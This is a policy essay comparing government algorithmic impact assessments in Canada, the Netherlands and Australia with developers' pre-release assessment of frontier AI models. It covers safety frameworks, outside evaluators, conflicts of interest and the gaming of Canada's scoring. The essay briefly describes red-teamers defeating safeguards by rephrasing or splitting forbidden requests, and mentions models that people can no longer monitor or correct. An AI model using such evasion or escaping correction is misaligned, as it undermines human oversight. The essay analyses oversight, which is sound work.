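# What government oversight of algorithms suggests for assessing frontier AI before release

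## How do governments assess their own algorithms, and how are frontier AI models assessed before release?

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured review of the harms a piece of software could do to people. The government agency that wants to use the software completes it, normally before the software goes into service. The nearest equivalent for the most capable AI models is a pre-deployment assessment, in which a company tests a new model and judges its dangers before letting outsiders use it. Canada has required AIAs from its federal departments since 2020, and the large AI companies began to publish the policies behind their assessments in 2023. Governments have therefore had a few more years in which things could go wrong and in which auditors, courts and journalists could document what happened.

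### Decisions by software

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or helps an official make one. Suppose a man applies for housing benefit, and software checks his stated income against tax records and recommends a refusal. A caseworker reads the recommendation and signs the refusal letter. The software still counts as an automated decision system, even though a caseworker signed the letter.

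The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies to software that assists or replaces a person's judgement in a decision affecting someone's rights, privileges or interests. This includes a program that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial, and a filter that picks which job applicants get an interview. It does not include an email spam filter, or a program that turns away applicants under 18 where the regulation itself sets that age, because applying that rule takes no judgement. The software does not have to use artificial intelligence. A short list of hand-written rules can count, since writing the rules required judgement. The directive excludes research and trials on sample data, but it covers a pilot as soon as the output affects a real client.

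Governments oversee their own algorithms in three main ways. One is the impact assessment, in which the people responsible for a planned system answer set questions before anyone uses it. The questions cover the problem it should solve, the data it draws on, whom a mistake would hurt and how badly, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that a government uses, with a short description of each. The Dutch national register held 1,421 descriptions in April 2026, and 513 organisations had joined it by June, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). One entry describes a system at the Dutch health inspectorate. New care providers fill in a form, and a decision tree (a fixed sequence of simple rules) helps inspectors choose which providers to look at first. The entry also shows that the system is in use, when the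 entry last changed, and that the inspectorate carried out a data protection assessment.

An oversight body is an institution outside an agency that can examine the agency's systems, such as a data protection authority, an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against the government) or a government test centre. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority coordinates the supervision of algorithms and AI. According to *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*, an article on the Dutch trade site Privacy-Web, the authority has called for a requirement that government organisations register their algorithms, arguing that citizens often cannot tell which algorithms an organisation uses or how it uses them.

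Registers and oversight bodies are still uncommon worldwide. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025. Fewer than one in five required disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems, and 28 had set up independent oversight bodies.

### Where impact assessment came from

Governments used impact assessments for other purposes before applying them to algorithms. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of large projects, such as dams or motorways, before going ahead with them. *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, traces public participation in impact assessment back to that law. Privacy assessments came later, and the EU's General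 Data Protection Regulation now requires a data protection impact assessment whenever an organisation plans high-risk processing of personal data.

Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, compared five established kinds of impact assessment (environmental, fiscal, privacy, data protection and human rights) and found the same ten components in each. These include the event that triggers an assessment, the people who carry it out and the public's access to the result. They consider the most important component to be the relationship between an "actor", who builds or runs the system and must account for it, and a "forum", which judges that account and can demand changes. They also caution that the "impacts" assessors record are stand-ins for harms and can differ from what people experience.

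Canada was the first to make the idea a standing rule for algorithms. Officials began drafting the rule in October 2017, launched it in March 2019 and required all new systems to comply from April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the senior official in charge of a programme to complete an assessment and publish the final results before the system goes into production. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score puts the system on one of four impact levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments should fill it in at the start of design and again shortly before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system they built.

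Systems at higher levels must meet stricter requirements. Review by qualified experts starts at level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. In the directive's 2023 text, a level III system also needed approval from the department's deputy head, its most senior civil servant, and a level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the tax agency, whose founding law exempts it. In February 2022, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute knew of no algorithmic impact assessment in use other than Canada's, and they counted five completed Canadian ones.

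The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) started as a structured conversation, which Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021. Responsibility lies with the organisation that plans the algorithm (Government of the Netherlands, *Impact Assessment Fundamental Rights and Algorithms*, 2022). *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) later drew lessons from 15 projects that had used the assessment.

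The second version of *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assessment session should run. It recommends that four to seven people meet in person under a moderator. A project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer must take part. The group discusses why the agency wants the algorithm, what it consists of, how staff will use it and which fundamental rights it affects, and records its answers and reasons. It then advises for or against deployment and sets conditions. The responsible official or politician can approve the advice and has to decide whether to accept any remaining risks.

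Dutch agencies do not have to use the IAMA. Central government agreed in 2022 to map the human-rights impact of new high-risk AI systems, using the IAMA or something comparable. In December 2025 the state secretary for digitalisation promised the Dutch Senate a decision by the end of 2026 on whether to make such assessments more binding, in a letter included in the Eerste Kamer's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2025). The IAMA's second version matches Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which requires a fundamental-rights assessment for high-risk systems, according to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026). The EU has postponed that requirement, which was due to take effect in August 2026.

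Australia was the last of the three to make impact assessment mandatory. The requirement took effect on 15 December 2025 with the second version of the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), as announced by the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which oversees the government's digital policy. Under the Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment*, agencies must check every new use of AI against set criteria while designing it. If a use meets the criteria, the agency must start an impact assessment then, finish it before deployment, and record the use in its internal register. For a high-risk use, the agency must also name a board or a senior executive to govern it, report it to the Digital Transformation Agency after deciding to deploy it, and review it at least once a year.

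The first of Australia's new requirements for agencies began on 15 June 2026 and the rest follow in December 2026, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026). Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to deal with uses they have not yet assessed. Australia therefore has almost no record to learn from yet.

All three governments assess a particular use of a system, such as its use in benefits, visas or inspections. Gerards and colleagues concede that their method can be hard to apply when an agency builds on a general-purpose AI model, which can do tasks as different as writing letters and writing computer programs. The agency nearly always buys such a model already trained from an outside supplier, and usually cannot find out what data went into it, how it was trained or what biases resulted. The company that trained the model holds most of the information about it. The method also needs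 a system with a clearly defined purpose, which a general-purpose model tends to lack.

### How developers assess a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at one year behind the best model. Nobody can list everything that people will do with a frontier model, so its developer mostly assesses what the model can do and what a malicious user could get out of it. The details differ from company to company, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI carry out their assessments in roughly the same order.

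The developer's staff first test whether the model can do things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, sometimes while training is still going on. Most companies' tests cover biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and the automation of AI research. To test hacking skill, staff might give the model a practice network with planted weaknesses and record how far it gets. For biology, they might ask it to find the fault in a laboratory procedure, or compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

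Testers also try to get the model's best performance, for instance by giving it tools and many attempts. They may use a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, because a test full of refusals would show little about what the model could do for someone who got around them.

Staff then compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published policy that lists which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The thresholds in these documents are mostly descriptions in words. A typical one is whether the model could give real help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological weapon. Test scores help answer this, but somebody still has to decide whether they amount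 to "real help". The company writes the thresholds itself and can revise them.

If a model reaches a threshold, or if staff cannot rule out that it has, the developer turns to safeguards. These include training the model to refuse forbidden requests, filtering requests and answers, monitoring user accounts, and protecting the model from theft. The developer's staff and hired specialists then try to defeat these safeguards by rephrasing forbidden requests, splitting them into innocent-looking pieces, or looking for wording that gets past the filters. The developer fixes what it can before release.

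Some models also undergo third-party evaluation, which means testing by people who do not work for the developer. These testers include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, CAISSI (called CAISI until 2026), and non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They depend on what the developer agrees to show them. Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so through a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

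Two related terms are easily confused with third-party evaluation. In an independent audit, an outsider checks whether an organisation follows stated rules, either its own or a regulator's, and may never test the model. An embedded assessment is a third-party evaluation in which the evaluators get much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee.

Staff then make a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether to release the model, release it only to selected customers, hold back some features or wait. Along with the model, the developer normally publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. System cards can run to hundreds of pages, but the developer chooses much of what goes into them and leaves out some results because they would help an attacker or a competitor.

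Release to outsiders triggers most of these steps, but developers often use a new model inside the company before then, to write code or help with research. This is called internal deployment. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that never reaches the public can still cause harm, and they want auditors to look at internal use as well.

In the United States, most assessment of frontier models before release is voluntary. No federal statute requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to show it to CAISI before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The act does not specify where they must set their thresholds. New York has passed a similar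 law, which takes effect in 2027.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that today's frontier models exceed.

### The two processes side by side

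The table's questions follow the components that Watkins and colleagues found in older forms of impact assessment. The middle column draws on Canada, the Netherlands and Australia.

| | A government agency's own algorithm | A frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses?** | The agency that plans to use the system. In Canada, qualified experts also review systems from impact level II upwards. | The developer's own staff. Government testers and other outsiders examine some models, on terms agreed with the developer. |
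| **When?** | Canada and Australia: from the design stage, with a final version before the system goes live and an update when it changes. The Dutch instrument also suits algorithms already in use. | During and after training, before release to outside users. Staff inside the company may already be using the model. |
| **Against what standard?** | A government-wide one: four impact levels in Canada, fundamental rights in the Netherlands, a common assessment tool in Australia. | The developer's own safety framework. The EU adds legal duties to evaluate models and reduce risks. California requires the largest developers to publish their framework. |
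| **Who sees the result?** | Canada: anyone, on a government website. Netherlands: the ministry encourages publication in the register. Australia: the agency itself, and the Digital Transformation Agency for high-risk uses. | Anyone can read the system card. Fuller results stay with the developer, which may share some of them with outside testers. |
| **Who can say no?** | Canada (2023 text): the deputy head at level III, the Treasury Board at level IV. Netherlands: the responsible official or politician. Australia: the agency, with a board or senior executive in charge of high-risk uses. | The developer's leadership. In the EU, the European Commission also has powers to restrict or withdraw a model. |

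## How far can a welfare algorithm be compared with a frontier AI model?

Governments have assessed their own algorithms for some years, and those assessments went wrong in several recognisable ways. We can conclude that companies' assessments of frontier AI models will probably go wrong in the same ways only if they share whatever caused the earlier failures. An agency's impact assessment and a company's system card are similar paperwork, but that is not enough to support the conclusion, since any two things are alike in some respect.

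### What the two have in common

Welfare agencies and AI developers both have a reason to approve the systems they assess: agencies want savings and developers want revenue. By the time a welfare agency assesses a new algorithm, its managers may have spent a year's budget on it and promised savings to a minister. A developer has customers waiting and rivals about to release. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and describe pressure inside AI companies on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

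Both kinds of assessor also make forecasts. Before launch, a Canadian department predicts who might be harmed, and an AI developer predicts in its system card what a very large number of strangers will manage to do with the model. Forecasts become outdated, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to update theirs on a schedule and whenever a system's function or scope changes. For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments are mostly one-off snapshots, and that companies often change a system without letting outsiders reassess it.

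Finally, outsiders depend on what the assessor shows them, and even an embedded assessment currently needs the company's consent to begin. Publicity does not remove this dependence on the company. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on how organisations document their algorithms, points out that even audits that made headlines led to changes only when the company chose to act, out of goodwill or to regain the public's trust.

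### Where they differ

A welfare algorithm has one job, such as helping to decide who gets housing benefit. An assessor can therefore identify the decision and the people it affects, and often the correct outcome, because the law sets out who qualifies. Staff can test a program that screens housing claims by checking a thousand old claims for mistakes. They can't draw a comparable sample for a frontier model, because it will be used for tasks as different as writing legal letters, computer code and wedding speeches.

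The harms differ too. A wrong refusal hurts the applicant, who usually knows that it happened. A government can often put some of the harm right afterwards, as Australia did when it repaid people whom its Robodebt scheme had unlawfully billed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI to cover deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons; unintended behaviour, up to a model that people can no longer monitor or correct; theft of the model; and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. A cyberattack can hurt people who have never used the model, and repayment could not undo the harm of an epidemic.

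Administrative law requires government agencies to have legal authority for what they decide about a person and to follow a fair procedure, and a court can overturn the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives the directive's aims as transparency, accountability and procedural fairness, which were already duties of the state. A private company has no general duty to explain a product launch to the public, and it has trade secrets to protect. The difference is smaller when an agency buys its software from a private supplier, which also has trade secrets.

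The Dutch register alone lists over 1,400 algorithms, whereas Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. A supervisor with thirty staff could not examine 1,400 systems closely, but might manage seven companies. However, with only seven companies, an evaluator that falls out with one of them loses a seventh of the companies it could evaluate.

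The last difference is how quickly the systems change. The Treasury Board Secretariat reviews its directive every two years, according to its *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions*. An agency may run the same system for longer than that. Frontier developers replace their models within months and adjust them in between. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about such a model can become misleading within days or weeks.

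Only some of these differences weaken the comparison. Open-ended use and fast turnover make forecasting harder, so if agencies struggle to foresee what a single-purpose program will do, developers of frontier models will probably struggle more. The difference in legal duties does weaken the comparison, because some remedies that work against a government depend on duties that companies don't have.

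### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from government algorithms carries over to frontier AI only if the cause of the weakness is present in both cases. Testing this means stating the weakness, working out its cause from the record, and checking whether that cause exists among frontier developers. If it does, the lesson holds even where nearly everything else differs, but similar paperwork is not enough for the lesson to apply.

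Finding the same cause in both cases gives a reason to expect the weakness in frontier AI, but does not prove that it has appeared, since something else about frontier AI might prevent it. Causes are also hard to identify, because a scandal usually has several, and two careful readers of the same inquiry can disagree about which mattered most.

One idea is that everyone affected by a system should have a right of appeal. Suppose a woman loses part of her benefit because software matched her to another person's wage record. She knows she never worked for that employer, but the agency will not find out unless she can reach someone with the power to change the decision. If the error stands, it is because the agency made a decision about a named person and gave her no way to correct the information it used. A right of appeal would give her a direct way to do so.

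Now suppose that a criminal uses a frontier model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and the same woman's operation is cancelled. The developer has made no decision about her, and there is no record for her to correct. She probably doesn't know that the criminal used a model, let alone which one. The decision that mattered was the company's decision to release the model, which it made months earlier and for everybody at once. An individual right of appeal does not carry over, because it depends on a decision about the individual.

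As with welfare algorithms, people should be able to appeal some decisions made with a frontier model. If a bank uses the model to turn down a loan, it is making a decision about the applicant based on information she could correct, so she should be able to appeal to the bank. Similarly, a customer should be able to appeal if a developer closes her account. More generally, someone outside an organisation needs to be able to contest its decisions. For the decision to release a model, that would have to be a body acting on behalf of the public, and it would have to act before the release.

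Appeals and impact assessments serve different purposes. Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), notes that an assessment, unlike privacy or anti-discrimination law, gives no particular person a right to enforce. He therefore judges it by its effect on the organisation that writes it and by what everyone else learns from it.

### What an organisation does to its own assessment

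Selbst, a legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote about proposals to make private companies assess their algorithms. He says these assessments are meant to make a system's builders think about its effects early, while it is still easy to change, and to leave a record of what they decided and why, which regulators and the public can use later. Selbst thinks assessments are most useful when a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, when its builders could estimate them but have too little reason to, and when the public has no other way of finding out. Frontier models meet all of these conditions before release.

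Only the company knows enough to do the work, so, in Selbst's words, "the industry will have a hand in its own governance". He describes what tends to happen next, drawing on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's studies of employment law. A law sets out a duty in general terms, and the company has to decide what the duty means in practice. It sets up an office, a training course or a form to deal with it. The people who run these translate the duty into terms the rest of the company cares about, such as cost, reputation and the risk of a lawsuit. Edelman found that firms talked more about diversity than discrimination because diversity was easier to present as good for business. In time even judges may accept the office and the form as evidence that the company has obeyed the law, whether or not the people the law was meant to protect are better off.

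This requires only a vague duty and an organisation with a different main purpose, not bad faith. Frontier developers' safety frameworks contain many vague duties, such as judging whether a model gives "real help" to someone making a weapon, and in their case the company writes the duties as well as interpreting them.

Selbst restricts his argument to companies and says that impact assessment in the public sector needs a separate discussion. But he notes that public agencies similarly reshape outside demands to fit their primary mission. For a welfare agency, that mission might be paying claims quickly or recovering overpayments. So the cause he identifies seems to pass the test, because it is present in both a ministry and an AI company, even though their main purposes differ.

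Selbst also criticizes the Canadian questionnaire, at least as it stood in 2021, because many of its questions have yes-or-no answers or a menu of options. For example, a department says whether its system will use personal information, and picks from a list who collected the training data. Selbst would rather have designers describe all their data sources, explain why they chose them, and say what effects they expect. Closed questions can only bring out problems that the form's author had already thought of. He cites a satirical paper in which an algorithm selects elderly people to be turned into food and is put through the standard checks for fairness, accountability and transparency. Those checks cover whether the algorithm picks people fairly, but not whether anyone should be doing this at all.

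His main remedy is for the law to specify some minimum results, including which harms count, and let companies decide what to do beyond them. He acknowledges that the more precise the rules are, the more a company will treat meeting them as all it has to do. Some companies do exceed requirements, though. He cites research on American trucking which found little social pressure for better environmental performance in highly competitive industries without regulation, but more voluntary effort from companies with large fleets and well-known names. Frontier developers are well known but also compete fiercely, so the finding could suggest either that they would do more than the law requires or that they would not.

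Selbst is more hopeful about the written record. According to the abstract of the published article, the learning goal "does not require full compliance to be successful". Once enough companies have described similar problems and fixes, one more report adds little, so a few evasive companies do not spoil the result. This seems right for hiring software, which has many vendors, but it is less convincing for frontier AI. If there are seven developers and two write empty reports, much of the record is missing, and the missing part may cover the most capable model. Learning from experience is also a poor plan for harms so severe that even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

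### Inspectors, supervisors, regulators and auditors

Most writers who look for precedents for overseeing frontier AI start from older and more dangerous industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, describes researchers who study the US nuclear and aviation regulators as possible models and look to nuclear law for ways to assign liability.

Belfield proposes an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. At first, companies would notify their government of large training runs. Later, they would have to argue before each run that it was acceptably safe. Auditors would check how the biggest data centres were using their chips, and eventually a regulator would decide whether high-risk models could be released. Belfield finds the analogy attractive because training a frontier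 model takes huge, visible and expensive equipment from very few suppliers. Each type of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He acknowledges that the case weakens if progress stops depending on ever more computing power. Inspectors also cannot learn what a finished model can do by counting chips, although they can detect a secret training run that way.

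Bank supervision offers a way to think about several companies getting into trouble together. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold buffers against losses and pass stress tests. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes something similar for risks that build up inside AI companies as they use their own models, along with a channel for reporting problems to a coordinator. A bank's buffer is measured in money, but a developer's margin of safety has no agreed unit, and the paper proposes its own measures for governments and companies to criticise and try out.

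The closest parallel to a decision about release is drug approval, where a company cannot sell a medicine until a regulator has judged the evidence. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that such a system deserves serious consideration for frontier AI, but would need a good deal of groundwork first. It notes that the US Food and Drug Administration had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. But those devices have a stated medical use, so they are closer to a welfare algorithm than to a general-purpose model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) names two obstacles. AI capability changes so quickly that an assessment before release has a moving target, and experts disagree more about what to measure than they do about the outcome of a clinical trial.

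Brundage and colleagues find financial audit the richest model because it shows that outsiders can examine highly confidential records and publish a conclusion that others rely on. They also see the collapses of the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as a warning of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) raises a similar concern, that new laws on algorithms leave much of the monitoring to outside auditors without strong enough safeguards against their economic dependence on the companies. Because there are fewer than a dozen frontier developers to serve as clients, that dependence could be worse than it ever was in accounting.

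*Beyond Training* (2026) compares AI oversight with the oversight of finance, medicines and aviation, and concludes that each offers only partial lessons. Government algorithms also offer only partial lessons, but they add two things that the older industries do not.

The record of government algorithm oversight is useful for frontier AI because it shows what happens in the years before a mature regulator exists. Nuclear, drug and bank regulators have large staffs, settled measurements and the power to stop a company. Canada and the Netherlands had little of this when they began overseeing government algorithms. They started with a questionnaire and a structured conversation, while researchers were still arguing about what to measure. Frontier AI is at about that stage now. Drug regulators are a better guide to what a mature regulator can achieve.

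Government cases also provide evidence about organisations that have no shareholders. If a weakness in the assessment of frontier models also appears in a government department, profit cannot be its only cause, and removing the profit motive would probably not cure it. Selbst, for example, cites a 2021 report in *The Globe and Mail* that Canada's privacy commissioner said the defence department had skirted the federal rules on using AI.

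The nuclear and aviation industries, which have decades of practice at preventing accidents, are better sources of lessons about rare catastrophes than government algorithms, which offer few.

### A proposal from the other direction

In Canada, ideas have also moved in the other direction, from advanced AI safety into proposals for the government's own rules. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) summarises the recommendations that AIGS Canada, an AI governance and safety group, sent to the Treasury Board Secretariat. The group wanted mandatory safety cases, continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and scenario planning for advanced AI systems in federal institutions. It asked for safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation because it thought the possible outcomes were bad enough to justify them.

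A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators of nuclear power plants have to produce one. For a benefits system, the agency might have to claim that the software will not wrongly stop anyone's payments, list the ways it could, and give evidence that each one is unlikely or that staff would catch it in time. This would partly address Selbst's complaint about closed questions, since the agency would have to set out its reasoning for others to challenge instead of choosing from a list of set answers.

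Replacing the questionnaire with a safety case would not change who writes it. An agency that wants its system approved can write a one-sided argument as easily as it can tick the convenient box, and perhaps more persuasively. In nuclear power, a regulator with its own engineers reads the case and can refuse a licence. Under the Canadian directive's 2023 text, approval came from inside the government even for the highest-impact systems. In the consultation on the directive's fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still listed increasing and verifying departments' compliance as a goal. If departments do not reliably complete a questionnaire, someone will have to enforce any requirement for a more demanding document.

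## What happens when an organisation assesses itself?

In Canada, the department that wants to use an automated system answers the questions that determine how strictly the government will treat the system. The questions, points and completed assessments are public, so an outsider can follow each step and redo the arithmetic.

### How answers become a level

A department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) as an online form with 106 questions. According to the Government of Canada's page on the tool, dated May 2026, 65 of the questions measure risk and can add up to 169 points. Up to 55 points come from questions about the data the system uses, and up to 52 from questions about its effects on people, such as on their rights, health and income. The rest come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

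A department can earn up to 77 points for precautions on the other 41 questions. Most of these points are for protecting privacy, checking the data and making decisions fairly, for instance by keeping a record of each decision that an auditor could follow. Ten points are for consulting people inside and outside the department.

The risk points, as a percentage of 169, put the system on one of four levels. The table gives the main duties at each level in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive.

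| Level | Score | Expert review | Who makes the final decision in a case? | Who approves the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The software may | No special approval |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The software may | No special approval |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must | The department's deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must | The Treasury Board |

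Other duties grow with the level. From level II, the department must explain its decision to any client it refuses a benefit. From level III, it must also publish a plain-language description of how the system works, train staff and plan for system breakdowns.

If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, its risk score falls by 15%. Otherwise, its precautions don't change the score.

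Suppose a department wants software to decide which disability payments to stop. Its answers to the risk questions total 98 of 169 points (58%), which puts the system on level III. The team then answers the questions about precautions. If it scores 61 of 77 points (79%), the risk score stays the same. One more point would bring it to 80.5% and earn a 15% deduction from the risk score, which would fall to 83.3 points, or 49.3% of the maximum, and move the system down to level II.

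The software would still stop the same people's payments. But the department would no longer need its deputy head's approval, and under the 2023 text it could let the software stop payments without a person making the final decision. These changes would result from the department's own answers, and a difference of a single point could be enough to cause them.

The deduction can lower a system's level at the other boundaries too. It can move a system scoring 88% from level IV to level III, so that the department's own deputy head approves it instead of a committee of ministers. It can also move a system scoring 29% down to level I, where no expert has to review it.

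There is a reasonable case for the deduction, since precautions reduce harm and departments have more reason to take them if they get credit. Eighty per cent is also a demanding mark. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance claims, the department earned only 29 points for precautions, so its risk score stayed at 30, though the system was on level I anyway. We should not assume that many departments get the deduction, let alone aim for it.

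The weakness is that a department can earn the credit through measures that don't replace the duties the credit removes. A department could earn most of its 62 points with privacy measures, data checks and consultations. The deduction would then remove the requirement that a person make the final decision, although good privacy measures don't help someone whose payments the software has wrongly stopped.

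*The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an early description of the tool from 2018, explains that the designers published the scoring so that teams could see exactly where their project picks up risk and where they could reduce it. Officials have since revised the questions and the scoring more than once, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). Open scoring helps a careful team find its weak spots, but it also lets a team that is one point away from a lower level see which answers would get it there.

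### What happens to "don't know"

The government instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about precautions, because a department that isn't sure whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. But it can understate risks, because a department that doesn't know whether its data has a problem gets the same score as one that knows it has none.

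This matters most for software from outside suppliers, where the department may know little about how the supplier built it. A system might score 90 points, or 53%, if the department knew everything about it. If ten of those points depend on facts that only the supplier knows, the department records 80 points, or 47%, which puts the system on level II instead of level III. This can happen without anyone lying, and the department may not realise that the missing answers changed the level.

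Frontier developers handle ignorance better when they add safeguards against a danger they cannot rule out. Canada could similarly score an unknown risk at the highest value until the department finds out. This would give departments a reason to press their suppliers for answers.

### The expert whom the department picks

Under the Government of Canada's guide to peer review, the reviewer compares the answers with the supporting documents and confirms the level. If the answers and documents don't match, the reviewer should pause until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. This is a real check on the arithmetic above, because a reviewer who found that a claimed audit trail did not exist could remove the sixty-second point.

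However, the department controls much of the process. It finds and chooses the reviewers, writes the statement of work, supplies the documents and pays any fee. The guide lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest, but leaves the department to judge whether the conflict is serious and what to do about it. The guide does give sensible advice, such as choosing reviewers from outside the department and not having two departments review each other's systems.

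The report goes to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, who is also the official responsible for the assessment. The reviewer may list major problems that call for substantial changes before launch. The department can accept the recommendations or give reasons for rejecting them. If secrecy, privacy or intellectual property prevents full publication, the department can write a summary in consultation with the reviewer and publish that instead.

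A reviewer in this position can embarrass a department but cannot stop it. Reviewers may also hope for more work from the same department, which gives them a reason to be lenient, although academics with reputations to protect have a reason to be strict.

The larger gap is at level I, where there is no reviewer. The department's answers determine the level, so they also determine whether anyone has to check the answers. An expert should still notice if a department puts a level III system on level II, but no expert has to review a system wrongly put on level I.

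Canadian officials have tried to strengthen the review. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed explicitly requiring experts to review the assessment and its supporting documents, as well as the system. It also proposed that departments send the Treasury Board Secretariat a summary before launch, approved by the official in charge of the programme, explaining how the use of the system is fair and effective and meets the directive's requirements. The Secretariat would learn about the system earlier, but still from the department's own account.

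### A visa queue, seen from both ends

Outsiders have studied one Canadian system unusually closely. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the software that Canada's immigration department uses to sort applications from abroad for temporary visas. They compared the department's published assessment and the peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The software sorts applications by complexity. It can decide that a routine applicant meets the eligibility rules, but an officer still checks whether the person may enter Canada, and only an officer can refuse a visa. According to the assessment, officers do not see the software's rules or its analysis, so neither should influence them.

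The department's answers put the system at level II. For effects on rights and freedoms, the department chose "little to no impact", partly because the software can only make decisions in the applicant's favour. This is a fair point, since a program that cannot refuse anyone is less dangerous than one that can.

The assessment gave outsiders little to check that answer against. Das and colleagues found that only nine of its 65 risk questions invite a long written answer. They could learn little about which facts about an applicant the software uses, how it defines a complex application, or how the sorting affects the rest of the process. The department reported bias tests, audit trails and logs of when officers overrode the software, but repeatedly noted that much of this material was not public.

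Experts at the National Research Council, a federal research body, carried out the peer review. They looked mainly at the software's statistical method, a decision tree that people can read and follow, and spent less time on how officers make decisions. They described the overall approach as "excellent, simple and clear". Reviewers with a background in statistics will naturally examine the statistics, so the choice of reviewer partly determines which problems a review can find.

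To study the applicants' side, Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five forums on immigration to Canada. They used software to sort the posts into 42 groups by topic, then closely read the three groups that dealt specifically with temporary visas. These contained about 5% of the posts.

The applicants were mostly trying to work out what the department wanted. One poster's friend had been refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours after reporting C$1,500 for the stay, and the poster asked whether that was too little. Others compared waiting times or wondered whether a US visa would speed things up. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused once was deciding whether to apply for them again before her baby arrived in November.

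Under the directive, level II effects are likely to be reversible and short-term. A refusal is reversible in the sense that the parents can apply again next year, but by then the birth will be over. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment gave too little weight to the harm of waiting. The form includes questions about how long effects last and whether they are reversible, so the department could have recorded this harm. The department seems to have answered with the software's decision in mind, whereas the applicants were thinking about the whole process.

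This study is better evidence of what the department left out of its answers than of what the software did. People who post about visas on Reddit are probably those with problems, and Das and colleagues do not treat them as representative. The study also lacked posts that users had deleted. Most importantly, an applicant cannot tell whether a delay came from the software, a shortage of officers or a security check. The software may well have shortened the wait for many people.

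### Five explanations for a bad assessment

It is tempting to put every weak assessment down to self-interest, but Canada's record suggests several causes, and they need different remedies.

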